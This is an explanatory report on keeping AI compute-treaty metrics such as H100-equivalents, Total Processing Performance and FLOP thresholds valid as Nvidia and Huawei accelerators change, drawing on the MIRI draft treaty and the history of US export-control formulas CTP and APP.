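# Keeping AI compute treaty metrics valid across new accelerator generations

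## What does a compute treaty count, and why does the count go out of date?

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits how much computing power states and companies may use to develop artificial intelligence. Developers train large AI systems on accelerators, which are chips built to do the arithmetic of AI training and inference (running a finished system). Few factories can make these chips, and a leading AI system needs thousands of them, so proposals to restrain AI development by treaty usually focus on the hardware. Because one chip may do many times the work of another, the drafters need a formula that converts different chips into amounts of a single quantity. The count goes out of date because chip designers keep changing the features that such a formula measures.

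No compute treaty exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, none drafted by a government. One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has full treaty text with numbers in it and is the running example here. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They call many of their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement is missing.

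The United States and China hold talks on AI, but no report of their talks mentions a limit on computing power. In September 2026 they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington had excluded chip export controls from its proposal for that channel, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The dialogue covers model testing and includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions that same week, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed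 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December. Among researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues explore how each country might check the other's AI safety commitments in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Operations, speed and bit length

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Training an AI system consists mostly of these operations, so their total roughly measures the size of a training run. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed. Engineers quote accelerator speeds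 in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second.

There is no settled rule for which operations belong in the total, so two parties could honestly report different totals for the same model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase that gives a model its general abilities. Under the European Union's AI Act, the total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

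A chip's speed also depends on the number format. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, called the bit length. The 32-bit format is called FP32 and the 16-bit format is called FP16, and there are also 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns, while four bits allow only 16. Shorter formats are less precise, but they need less circuitry and less traffic to and from memory, so a chip can usually process more numbers per second. An accelerator therefore has a separate speed for each format it supports, and a figure in FLOP/s means little without the format.

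### The unit in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after the H100, an Nvidia accelerator. One H100-equivalent is 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is the measure that US export controls use for chips, and its purpose is to put speeds in different formats on one scale by multiplying each speed by its bit length:

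TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In a multiply-accumulate operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. The figure must be "non-sparse", meaning that it excludes the higher speeds a chip can reach by skipping zeros in the data. For the H100 the sum runs:

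2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

The draft requires any group of connected accelerators with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility (a parallel limit applies to memory). Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 16 × 15,824 = 253,184. Their combined FP16 speed is 15,824 TFLOP/s, which matches the TPP of a single chip only because the number of chips and the bit length are both 16. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, and so would Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. The limit is meant to be high enough that private individuals would hardly ever cross it, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and low enough that nobody could easily combine clusters below it to carry out a forbidden training run.

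The draft limits training runs by their total operations. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. At the cluster limit, sixteen H100s running continuously at full FP16 speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. The limit makes a banned run very slow on unmonitored hardware, as Scher and colleagues intend, but does little to stop an owner from passing the Monitored Threshold unannounced.

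For runs that use other formats, the draft counts either the FP16-equivalent number of operations or the actual number, whichever is higher. The definition gives no conversion factor. If operations are converted by bit length, as in TPP, 10^24 operations in FP32 count as 2 × 10^24, while 10^24 operations in an 8-bit format still count as 10^24 because the actual number is higher than the FP16 equivalent.

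The same FLOP limit can set different ceilings depending on how a treaty defines a FLOP. An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. The upper figure is the same as MIRI's, but Miotti defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Converted by bit length, the 2023 ceiling is twice as high as MIRI's 2025 ceiling. Read literally, the 2023 ceiling is much looser still, because the text does not count 16-bit operations as FLOP at all and has no rule for converting them.

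### Metric, rating, exchange rate and threshold

People who speak of "updating" a compute limit may have any of four changes in mind.

| | What it is | In the MIRI draft | Whom a revision affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | the quantity counted and its formula | TPP for clusters, FLOP for training runs | owners of every type of chip |
| Rating | the number a chip type receives under the metric | 15,824 for the H100 | owners of that type |
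| Exchange rate | the ratio at which one chip type counts against another | a chip with a TPP of 31,648 counts as two H100s | parties that hold more of one type than of the other |
| Threshold | the level at which a duty or ban begins | 16 H100-equivalents; 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | everyone near the line |

In the MIRI draft, the exchange rates are calculated by dividing the ratings, so nobody has to negotiate them. A treaty could instead list a rate for each chip, but the parties would then have to negotiate each one separately.

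The distinction between revising a threshold and revising an exchange rate matters most when the parties own different hardware. Suppose one country holds 1,000 chips of type X, its rival holds 500 of type Y, and the treaty counts each Y as two X, so their holdings are equal. If a review then concludes that a Y does the work of three X, the rival's holding rises from 1,000 to 1,500 in units of X, although it has bought no chips. If the parties had instead lowered a common threshold by a third, both would have lost the same headroom. Because revising an exchange rate changes the parties' relative positions as well as the treaty's strictness, they would probably fight harder over it than over a threshold.

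Drafters have focused mostly on thresholds. Miotti calls them imperfect proxies and provides for a yearly conference to review them, but doesn't provide for a separate review of the definition of a FLOP. The MIRI draft does let a technical body propose changes to definitions, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

### How growth overtakes a fixed threshold

Suppose the metric and every rating stay accurate. A fixed threshold still drifts, and it can drift in either direction.

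A fixed training threshold becomes too tight as computing gets cheaper and training runs get larger. The compute behind notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At fourfold a year, a typical large run grows 64-fold in three years, so a threshold that once covered a handful of exceptional projects soon covers routine work. The cluster limit also becomes too tight. If the price of computing capacity halved three times, 16 H100-equivalents would cost about $62,500, and small firms and some hobbyists would own clusters subject to inspection under the treaty.

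Meanwhile the threshold becomes too loose, because better algorithms get more capability from each operation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that holds, after a little over four years a run at the Monitored Threshold would match what a run at the Strict Threshold could achieve when the treaty was signed. To give the same protection, the cluster limit would have to shrink at the same pace, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. The drafters recognize that this would lead to monitoring consumer computers, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

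Cheaper hardware is thus a reason to raise the limit, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The parties cannot just write a fixed schedule of reductions into the treaty, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports gains equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or a factor of about 40 over four years. A threefold gain each year would give a factor of 81 over the same period. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations required by a factor of 7.2.

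Lowering the threshold also stops being useful below a certain point. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents is already far below that, so enforcing it depends on other methods, such as sales records, informants and tracking each chip from the factory.

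### How a new number format changes the operation

The FP16 speed and the TPP in MIRI's draft definition of an H100-equivalent agree for the H100 but may not for its successors. For example, a chip that reaches 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 8,000 in a 4-bit format would be roughly one H100-equivalent by its FP16 speed, but roughly two by its 4-bit TPP (8,000 × 4 = 32,000). The definition does not make clear which format to use, so one party could declare half as many H100-equivalents for a hall of these chips as the other party would calculate.

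Short formats also make the draft's limit on clusters inconsistent with its limits on training. A 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one toward TPP, but just as much toward a training run's total. A cluster exactly at the limit, with a TPP of 253,184, could perform 63,296 TFLOP/s if all that capacity were available in a 4-bit format. It would then reach 10^24 counted operations in six months, instead of the two years it would take in a 16-bit format.

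Whether this is a loophole depends on how much a 4-bit operation contributes to training. If it contributes nearly as much as a 16-bit operation, TPP understates what the cluster can do, and the protection has weakened by a factor of almost four. If it contributes about a quarter as much, TPP is accurate and the training rule overstates the size of the run. That contribution can change as engineers learn to train with lower-precision numbers, so a weight that was fair when the treaty was signed may later be wrong even if the chip hasn't changed.

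### How the bottleneck moves

TPP measures arithmetic at full speed, but an accelerator's arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other accelerators. A designer can therefore raise a chip's useful output by increasing its memory bandwidth, without changing its TPP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other features, including high-bandwidth memory, matter for training, but judge that they matter less than operations per second. That judgement is based on the chips and methods of 2025, and a new architecture could make it wrong.

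Chips with the same TPP can differ in how useful they are for training, partly because TPP does not count the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The group can answer users' questions efficiently, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it cannot usefully join a larger training run, which requires the chips to exchange far more data. Its TPP is the same as that of 128 identical chips with fast outside connections. Scher and Thiergart also suggest developing accelerators that can only do inference. Such a chip would have the same TPP as a training chip with the same arithmetic speed.

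Software advances can also make a treaty's metrics go out of date. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network. The bandwidth threshold is useful only while training across distant sites needs fast links, and Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one. Sites with slow links would still count as one cluster under the last criterion, but inspectors could no longer establish this by measuring bandwidth and would have to find out what the chips were computing.

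## What changes from one accelerator generation to the next?

A new generation improves some of a chip's specifications far more than others, and makes a few worse. Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator in late 2026, has about four times the 16-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It also has almost nine times the 8-bit speed, nearly six times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory. A treaty could fairly count one Rubin as four H100s or as nine, depending on whether its formula uses 16-bit or 8-bit speed.

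### The chips on sale in late 2026

The speeds below are dense speeds, which exclude the gains from skipping zeros. A linked group is a set of chips that the maker joins with its fastest connections. The Hopper and Blackwell figures come mostly from Nvidia's own comparison of September 2025, and the Rubin figures from Nvidia's specifications as of October 2026. The 16-bit speed of Blackwell Ultra comes from Lockwood's public reference on AI hardware. The 16-bit speed of the original Blackwell follows from an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Rubin is about 1.6 times as fast.

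| Nvidia accelerator | H100 (Hopper) | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | no such format | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 192 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Chips in a linked group | 8 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

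Xu (2025) presented the roadmap for Huawei's Ascend accelerators in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. Huawei promised two versions of the Ascend 950 for 2026, and both are now on sale. The 950PR figures are Lockwood's for the Atlas 350, a card with that chip that Huawei has sold since March 2026. The 950DT figures are for the 64-chip cabinet in Huawei's July 2026 specifications for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the company's largest linked system on sale. The speed for the older 910C is Xu's total for a 384-chip system divided by 384. The memory figures for the 910C and the planned 960 come from Tom's Hardware's table of the 2025 roadmap.

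| Huawei accelerator | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350) | Ascend 950DT (SuperPoD) | Ascend 960 (planned for 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | about 780 | 425 | 486 | not announced |
| 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | integers only | 804 | 919 | 2,000 |
| 4-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | no such format | 1,561 | 1,783 | 4,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 112 | 96 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
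| Chips in a linked group | 384 | 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

Huawei's 950 chip is about 40% slower than the earlier 910C in 16-bit arithmetic. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei shrank the two main pieces of silicon in each chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because its Chinese manufacturer produces fewer defective chips at the smaller size. The 950 also added shorter number formats, and its 4-bit speed is more than twice the 910C's 16-bit speed. Whether the 950 is a step back depends on how valuable those formats are.

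Huawei now expects the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The 970 is to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (Yang, 2026), a report from the company's September conference. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (Dong and Bai, 2026) says the 960 will come in linked groups of up to 4,096 chips, compared with 1,024 before. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, in 2028.

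A treaty body could not safely rate these chips from their announcements. Xu promised 144 GB of memory for the 950DT and linked groups of 8,192 chips, but the SuperPoD on sale has 96 GB per chip and groups of at most 1,024 chips. When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, but by October Nvidia listed 19.2 TB/s.

### Where the two definitions of an H100-equivalent diverge

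The MIRI draft's two definitions of an H100-equivalent, 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 and a TPP of 15,824, come apart for Blackwell Ultra, because its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed. Multiplying speed by bit length gives its TPP in each format:

16-bit: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000

8-bit: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000

4-bit: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The chip counts as 2.5 H100s by its FP16 speed (2,500 ÷ 989) and 3.8 by its highest TPP (60,000 ÷ 15,824). The two definitions agree as long as speed no more than doubles each time the bit length halves. This was true of the original Blackwell, so adding 4-bit arithmetic did not by itself make the definitions diverge. Rubin's speed already more than doubles from 16 bits to 8.

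| Accelerator | H100-equivalents by FP16 speed | Highest TPP | H100-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 15,824 | 1.0 |
| Blackwell | 2.5 | 40,000 (every format) | 2.5 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 | 60,000 (4-bit) | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 140,000 (8-bit and 4-bit) | 8.8 |
| Ascend 950DT (SuperPoD) | 0.49 | 7,776 (16-bit) | 0.49 |

The Huawei chip gets the same rating under either definition, so the choice of definition determines how many Chinese chips count as one American chip. One Rubin counts as about eight 950DTs by FP16 speed and as 18 by TPP. The choice also determines which country's largest machine has the higher rating. A Rubin rack with 72 chips comes to 291 H100-equivalents by FP16 speed and 637 by TPP, while a full Huawei SuperPoD of 1,024 chips comes to about 503 by either. Under a common ceiling, the United States would have reason to argue for FP16 and China for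 TPP.

Switching metrics would also change national totals. Epoch AI, which rates chips by TPP, estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. Most of Nvidia's total is Blackwell Ultra and Rubin chips. Rating chips by FP16 speed instead would reduce the count for each Blackwell Ultra by a third and for each Rubin by more than half, but would leave Huawei's total roughly unchanged.

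Likewise, the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster would allow three Rubins if measured by FP16 speed, but only one if measured by TPP. The version of the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It defines a cluster's capacity as the sum of its chips' TPP, which suggests the stricter reading but doesn't specify which number format to use.

If the treaty did specify the highest TPP in any format, the same formula would work for many new chips. A chip that is only faster would just need a new rating. The formula would also still work when designers drop a format. Lockwood lists one version of Blackwell Ultra at 1.2 TFLOP/s in FP64, the 64-bit format used for scientific simulation, down from 37 for its predecessor. Under a treaty that measured chips in FP64, the rating would have fallen by 97% even though the new chip was better for AI.

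### Changes that need a tighter definition

A 4-bit format has only 16 patterns, too few to cover the range of values in an AI model, so chipmakers give each block of numbers a shared scaling factor. The largest number in Nvidia's basic 4-bit format is 6. If the largest value in a block is 0.012, the chip can store a factor of 0.002 and record 0.012 as 6 and 0.004 as 2. Dividing 0.0052 by the factor gives 2.6, which the format does not include, so the chip records the value as 3 and reads it back as 0.006.

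The formats differ in how many numbers share a scaling factor. Nvidia's NVFP4 has an 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, and MXFP4, which Nvidia's and Huawei's chips both support, has one for every 32 (*Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!*, 2026). Huawei's own 4-bit format, HiF4, is due with the Ascend 960 and attaches 32 bits of scaling data to every 64 numbers (*HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference*, 2026). Eight of those bits scale the whole block, and the other 24 adjust smaller groups within it.

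With the scaling data included, a number takes 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4 or HiF4. The draft multiplies speed by the "bit length of the multiply input", which could mean either 4 or 4.5. For Blackwell Ultra, using 4.5 instead of 4 raises the rating from 3.8 to 4.3 H100-equivalents. An annex that states the bit length of each format would remove the ambiguity, but the parties would have to add an entry whenever a company invented a new format.

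Deciding how much a short-format operation should count is harder. Nvidia reports that NVFP4 is often within about 1% of the accuracy of 8-bit arithmetic in inference. If so, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit lets Blackwell Ultra do up to three times as much useful inference, while its TPP rises by only half. Xu makes a similar claim for HiF8, Huawei's 8-bit format, which he says has precision close to FP16 at about the speed of FP8. Both claims come from companies that sell the chips. Short formats are also no longer only for inference. Nvidia markets Rubin's 35,000 TFLOP/s as a training speed, and *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) applies Huawei's format to pre-training. The formula's weights may therefore need revising as well as its list of formats.

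Excluding sparse speeds also takes more care than it used to. On Hopper and the original Blackwell, the sparse speed was exactly twice the dense speed, so an inspector with only the sparse figure could halve it. Rubin's sparse 4-bit speed is 50,000 TFLOP/s and its dense 4-bit speed is 35,000. Halving the sparse figure would understate the chip's dense speed by almost 30%, and using it unchanged would raise the chip's rating from 8.8 to 12.6 H100-equivalents.

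The definition also doesn't specify which parts of the chip to count. Ascend chips have Cube cores, which multiply whole tables of numbers, and Vector cores for other arithmetic. Lockwood notes that Huawei's speeds for the 950PR combine the two. The fullest version reaches 486 TFLOP/s in 16-bit, 919 in 8-bit and 1,784 in 4-bit. Since only the Cube cores double their speed each time the bit width halves, they must supply about 433 of the 486. Leaving out the Vector cores would lower the chip's 16-bit rating by 11%.

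Chips sold under the same name can also have different ratings. Huawei sells the 950DT with different numbers of working cores. Its totals work out to 425 TFLOP/s per chip in 16-bit for the eight-chip Atlas 650E server and 486 for the SuperPoD. The fastest version in Huawei's technical documents reaches 547, 29% more than the one in the server. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is rated at 2,250 TFLOP/s in the company's eight-chip servers and 2,500 in its racks. A treaty could rate each configuration separately.

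Even the number of chips in a machine can be unclear. Lockwood recounts that Nvidia first called the Rubin rack NVL144 and later NVL72. The rack has 72 packages, each with two large pieces of silicon called dies, so both numbers are defensible. If a treaty gave a rating "per GPU" without defining "GPU", one party could count twice as many in the same rack as the other.

### Changes that need a new formula

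Language models answer a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the entire prompt at once. This takes a lot of arithmetic, so prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In the second, called decode, the chip produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It must read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

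Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training, using the same die for both. Epoch AI attributes the split to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory in China, which led Huawei to save its supply for the chip that benefits most. The 950PR in the Atlas 350 card and the 950DT in the Atlas 650E server have the same speed in every format, so both have a TPP of 6,800. But the 950DT reads its memory almost three times as fast. Suppose a model's parameters take up 80 GB and the chip must read all of them for each token. The 950PR could then produce at most about 17 tokens a second for a single user, and the 950DT at most 50.

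No clarification of TPP can distinguish these two chips. If the parties added a term for memory bandwidth, no single weight would be right for both prefill, where the chips are nearly equal, and decode, where the ratio approaches three to one. The parties could choose the weight that suits the task that worries them most, probably training, and accept errors on the others. They could also set separate limits for arithmetic and bandwidth, but would then have a second number to verify and revise.

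A formula with a bandwidth term could still fail on designs that hold data in on-chip memory. This memory is very fast because it sits on the same die as the arithmetic units, but it takes up so much space that a chip can hold little of it. Nvidia sells racks of such chips, called the Groq 3 LPX, to work alongside Rubin racks on inference. Each Groq 3 chip has about 500 MB of on-chip memory, according to Hashrate Index, compared with Rubin's 288 GB of separate memory. A trillion-parameter model in NVFP4 takes up about 560 GB, so holding it would require two Rubins or more than 1,100 Groq chips.

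A bandwidth term that covered only separate memory would miss the Groq chip's main strength, while one that also covered on-chip memory would count a speed that applies to only a very small part of a large model. The chip has so little memory that a limit on memory capacity would hardly affect it. Any formula that adds up the ratings of individual chips also assumes that each chip contributes the same amount whatever it is connected to, but Nvidia sells the two kinds of rack as a pair because each does part of the job better than the other.

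The same assumption is doubtful for racks that makers sell as one machine. Nvidia writes that its Blackwell Ultra rack "acts as a single massive GPU", and Xu calls a SuperPoD a single logical machine. Makers link so many chips to reduce the time the chips spend waiting for each other's data. Yang reports Huawei's claim that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of conventional servers. In Huawei's simulations, a cluster of 100,000 chips in groups of about 4,000 used 2.75 times as much of its theoretical speed as one in groups of eight, though both would have the same total TPP.

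A 2.75-fold gain is probably near the top of the range. A cluster that loses 40% of its time to communication would become at most 1.67 times as fast if that loss disappeared, so a 2.75-fold gain would require a cluster that loses at least 64% of its time this way. Even a 1.67-fold gain is larger than the gap between the two H100-equivalent ratings of Blackwell Ultra.

The draft's bandwidth test determines whether chips belong to the same cluster, but doesn't affect how much each chip counts. A formula that reflected the benefit of linking chips would need a term for group size. Huawei sells the same 950DT in groups of 64 or 1,024, so that chip would have two ratings, and an owner could change its rating by rewiring the data hall.

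## Why did export controls abandon their first formula for computer performance?

The United States has already tried a formula, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), that weighted operations by bit length and adjusted for the links between processors. CTP was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and officials used it from the early 1990s to decide which computers needed an export licence. They dropped it for complete computers in 2006 because it rated ordinary processors too high and the most powerful scientific machines too low.

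### How CTP rated a computer

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export office, contains the full method. Officials first worked out how many operations per second each arithmetic unit could perform in theory, counting an integer addition as a third of a floating-point operation. They then multiplied that rate by a weight for the bit length:

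weight = 1/3 + bit length ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation therefore had a weight of 1, a 32-bit operation two-thirds and a 16-bit operation one half.

Finally, officials added the units together at a discount that depended on how they were connected. If the processors had separate memories, the first counted in full, the 2nd to the 32nd at 75%, the 33rd to the 64th at 60%, the 65th to the 256th at 45% and the rest at 30%. Slow links could lower these shares further. A machine with 100 processors of 100 MTOPS each, joined by fast links, came to:

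100 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 36 × 0.45) = 5,965 MTOPS

Nobody had to run the machine to rate it. If the maker's manual or brochure claimed that the machine's units worked simultaneously, officials assumed that they did.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. In 2002 the threshold for sales to China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS. The table's thresholds from 1996 onward are for "Tier 3", a group of countries that Washington considered proliferation risks, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

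| Date of rule or announcement | Level in MTOPS | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | first definition of a high-performance computer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | newer machines, and a compromise with Japan |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for others | a reform that sorted countries by risk |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for others | faster microprocessors; start of six-monthly reviews |
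| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | the next review |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | wide commercial availability of machines up to that level |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | a further review; President Clinton wanted to end the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | servers with Intel's Itanium processor |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, nearly doubling every year. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold.

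The last rise followed a particular product, a popular server with 32 Itanium processors, and allowed companies to sell it to Tier 3 countries without a licence. Each processor was rated at 6,500 MTOPS. The server was rated at 190,000 rather than 32 × 6,500 = 208,000 because of the discount for linked processors.

Officials raised the levels in August 2000 for a similar reason. They had previously set separate levels for military and civilian buyers because they thought eight-processor machines were harder to obtain and assemble than four-processor ones. According to the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), they dropped the distinction once the parts for both kinds of machine were available worldwide.

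The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, criticised this approach. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the auditors found officials had considered which computers were on the market but not which military uses they needed to prevent. Officials had also not defined "widely available" or "controllable".

The US also had to deal with other suppliers. It had coordinated supercomputer sales with Japan, the other main maker, under an agreement since 1984. In 1993 the US decided on its own to raise the agreement's threshold to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and would go no higher than 1,500. The US rule of February 1994 adopted 1,500, although the Bureau of Export Administration noted that the US was still seeking 2,000.

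Later increases went through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members revised their lists in December 2002, and the United States implemented the revision a year later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), this raised the general control level from 28,000 MTOPS to 190,000.

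### The waiting periods Congress imposed

Congress made it harder for the President to raise the levels. The 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The department had 24 hours to forward the notice to the other agencies. If one of them objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence, according to Counsel Stack's text of *50 U.S.C. § 4604*.

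Under *Public Law 105–85* (1997), the President could raise the 2,000 figure only after reporting to Congress on the availability of such computers abroad, their possible military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level took effect 180 days after the report. Removing a country from the list took 120 days.

In October 2000 the U.S. Congress cut the wait before a new performance level could take effect from 180 days to 60, not counting days after a final adjournment. *HR 3680 IH*, a House bill, would have cut it to 30. McLoughlin and Fergusson at one point give the earlier wait as 120 days, which was the period for removing a country.

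The 180-day wait was about as long as the interval between reviews, so the notification level was usually one revision behind. For example, President Clinton reported a rise from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS on 30 August 2000, and it took effect on 26 February 2001. The shorter wait did not apply because he sent his report before Congress changed the law. By the time exporters could use the new notification level, he had already announced further changes to the licensing levels.

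### Why higher thresholds could not fix CTP

Raising the threshold cannot correct a formula that ranks machines in the wrong order. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Federal Register rule that replaced CTP, later explained the old formula's faults.

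One fault came from short operations. Makers of ordinary processors had added multimedia instructions, which perform several operations on short numbers at once. These help with pictures and sound but do little for scientific work that needs 64-bit precision. Suppose a floating-point unit can perform either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations per cycle. CTP took the higher of the two ratings:

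64-bit: 1 × 1 = 1

16-bit: 4 × 0.5 = 2

Officials estimated that short operations inflated the ratings of some cheap processors, making them look up to twice as capable at 64-bit scientific computing as they were.

CTP's other fault was that it did not account for the advantages of vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Vector supercomputers were much better than ordinary machines at some military and scientific problems, yet a group of cheap processors could get the same rating as a special-order vector machine. Raising the threshold to exempt the cheap processors would therefore also have exempted the vector machines, which officials most wanted to control.

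### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. The 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on it in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. The formula appears in the rule's technical note:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's theoretical peak speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new control level for a complete computer was 0.75 WT.

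Officials gave the example of a 4 GHz Itanium with two cores, a chip of the kind they expected by the end of 2007, and rated it at 0.0384 WT. That rating implies 32 operations per cycle:

4 billion cycles per second × 32 operations = 0.128 trillion operations per second

0.128 × 0.3 = 0.0384 WT

A vector processor with the same peak speed would rate 0.128 × 0.9 = 0.1152 WT. A computer could contain 19 of the Itaniums but only six of the vector processors without exceeding 0.75 WT.

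Officials based the weights on an analysis of applications and on Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of equations. They called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation of how other machines performed relative to vector machines.

APP has no discount for linked processors, which makes it much easier to calculate than CTP. Like CTP, it does not combine processors that communicate over an ordinary local network. A buyer could therefore link many permitted machines without the combined system counting as a computer above the threshold. This may be tolerable in a rule about individual shipments, but a treaty that limits total capacity would have to count the whole cluster.

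The two formulas, and the TPP measure that US officials later adopted for AI chips, give very different weights to operations shorter than 64 bits. This table shows how much one such operation counts compared with a 64-bit operation.

| Bit length | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

If a chip's speed doubles each time the bit length halves, its TPP stays the same, but its CTP is 3.3 times as high at 8 bits as at 64. TPP avoids the inflation that helped discredit CTP, at least for chips that follow this pattern.

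APP avoids this problem by ignoring short operations, which made sense for nuclear simulation but would fail for AI. Blackwell Ultra performs 1.2 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. With a weight of 0.3, it would rate only 0.36 WT, less than half the 2006 threshold for a complete computer.

### The alternatives officials rejected

The simplest alternative was to count processors. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the General Accounting Office found no agreed definition of a processor and warned that unusually powerful single processors would need exceptions. Nvidia's two names for its Rubin rack, one based on the number of packages and the other on the number of dies, show that there is still no agreed definition.

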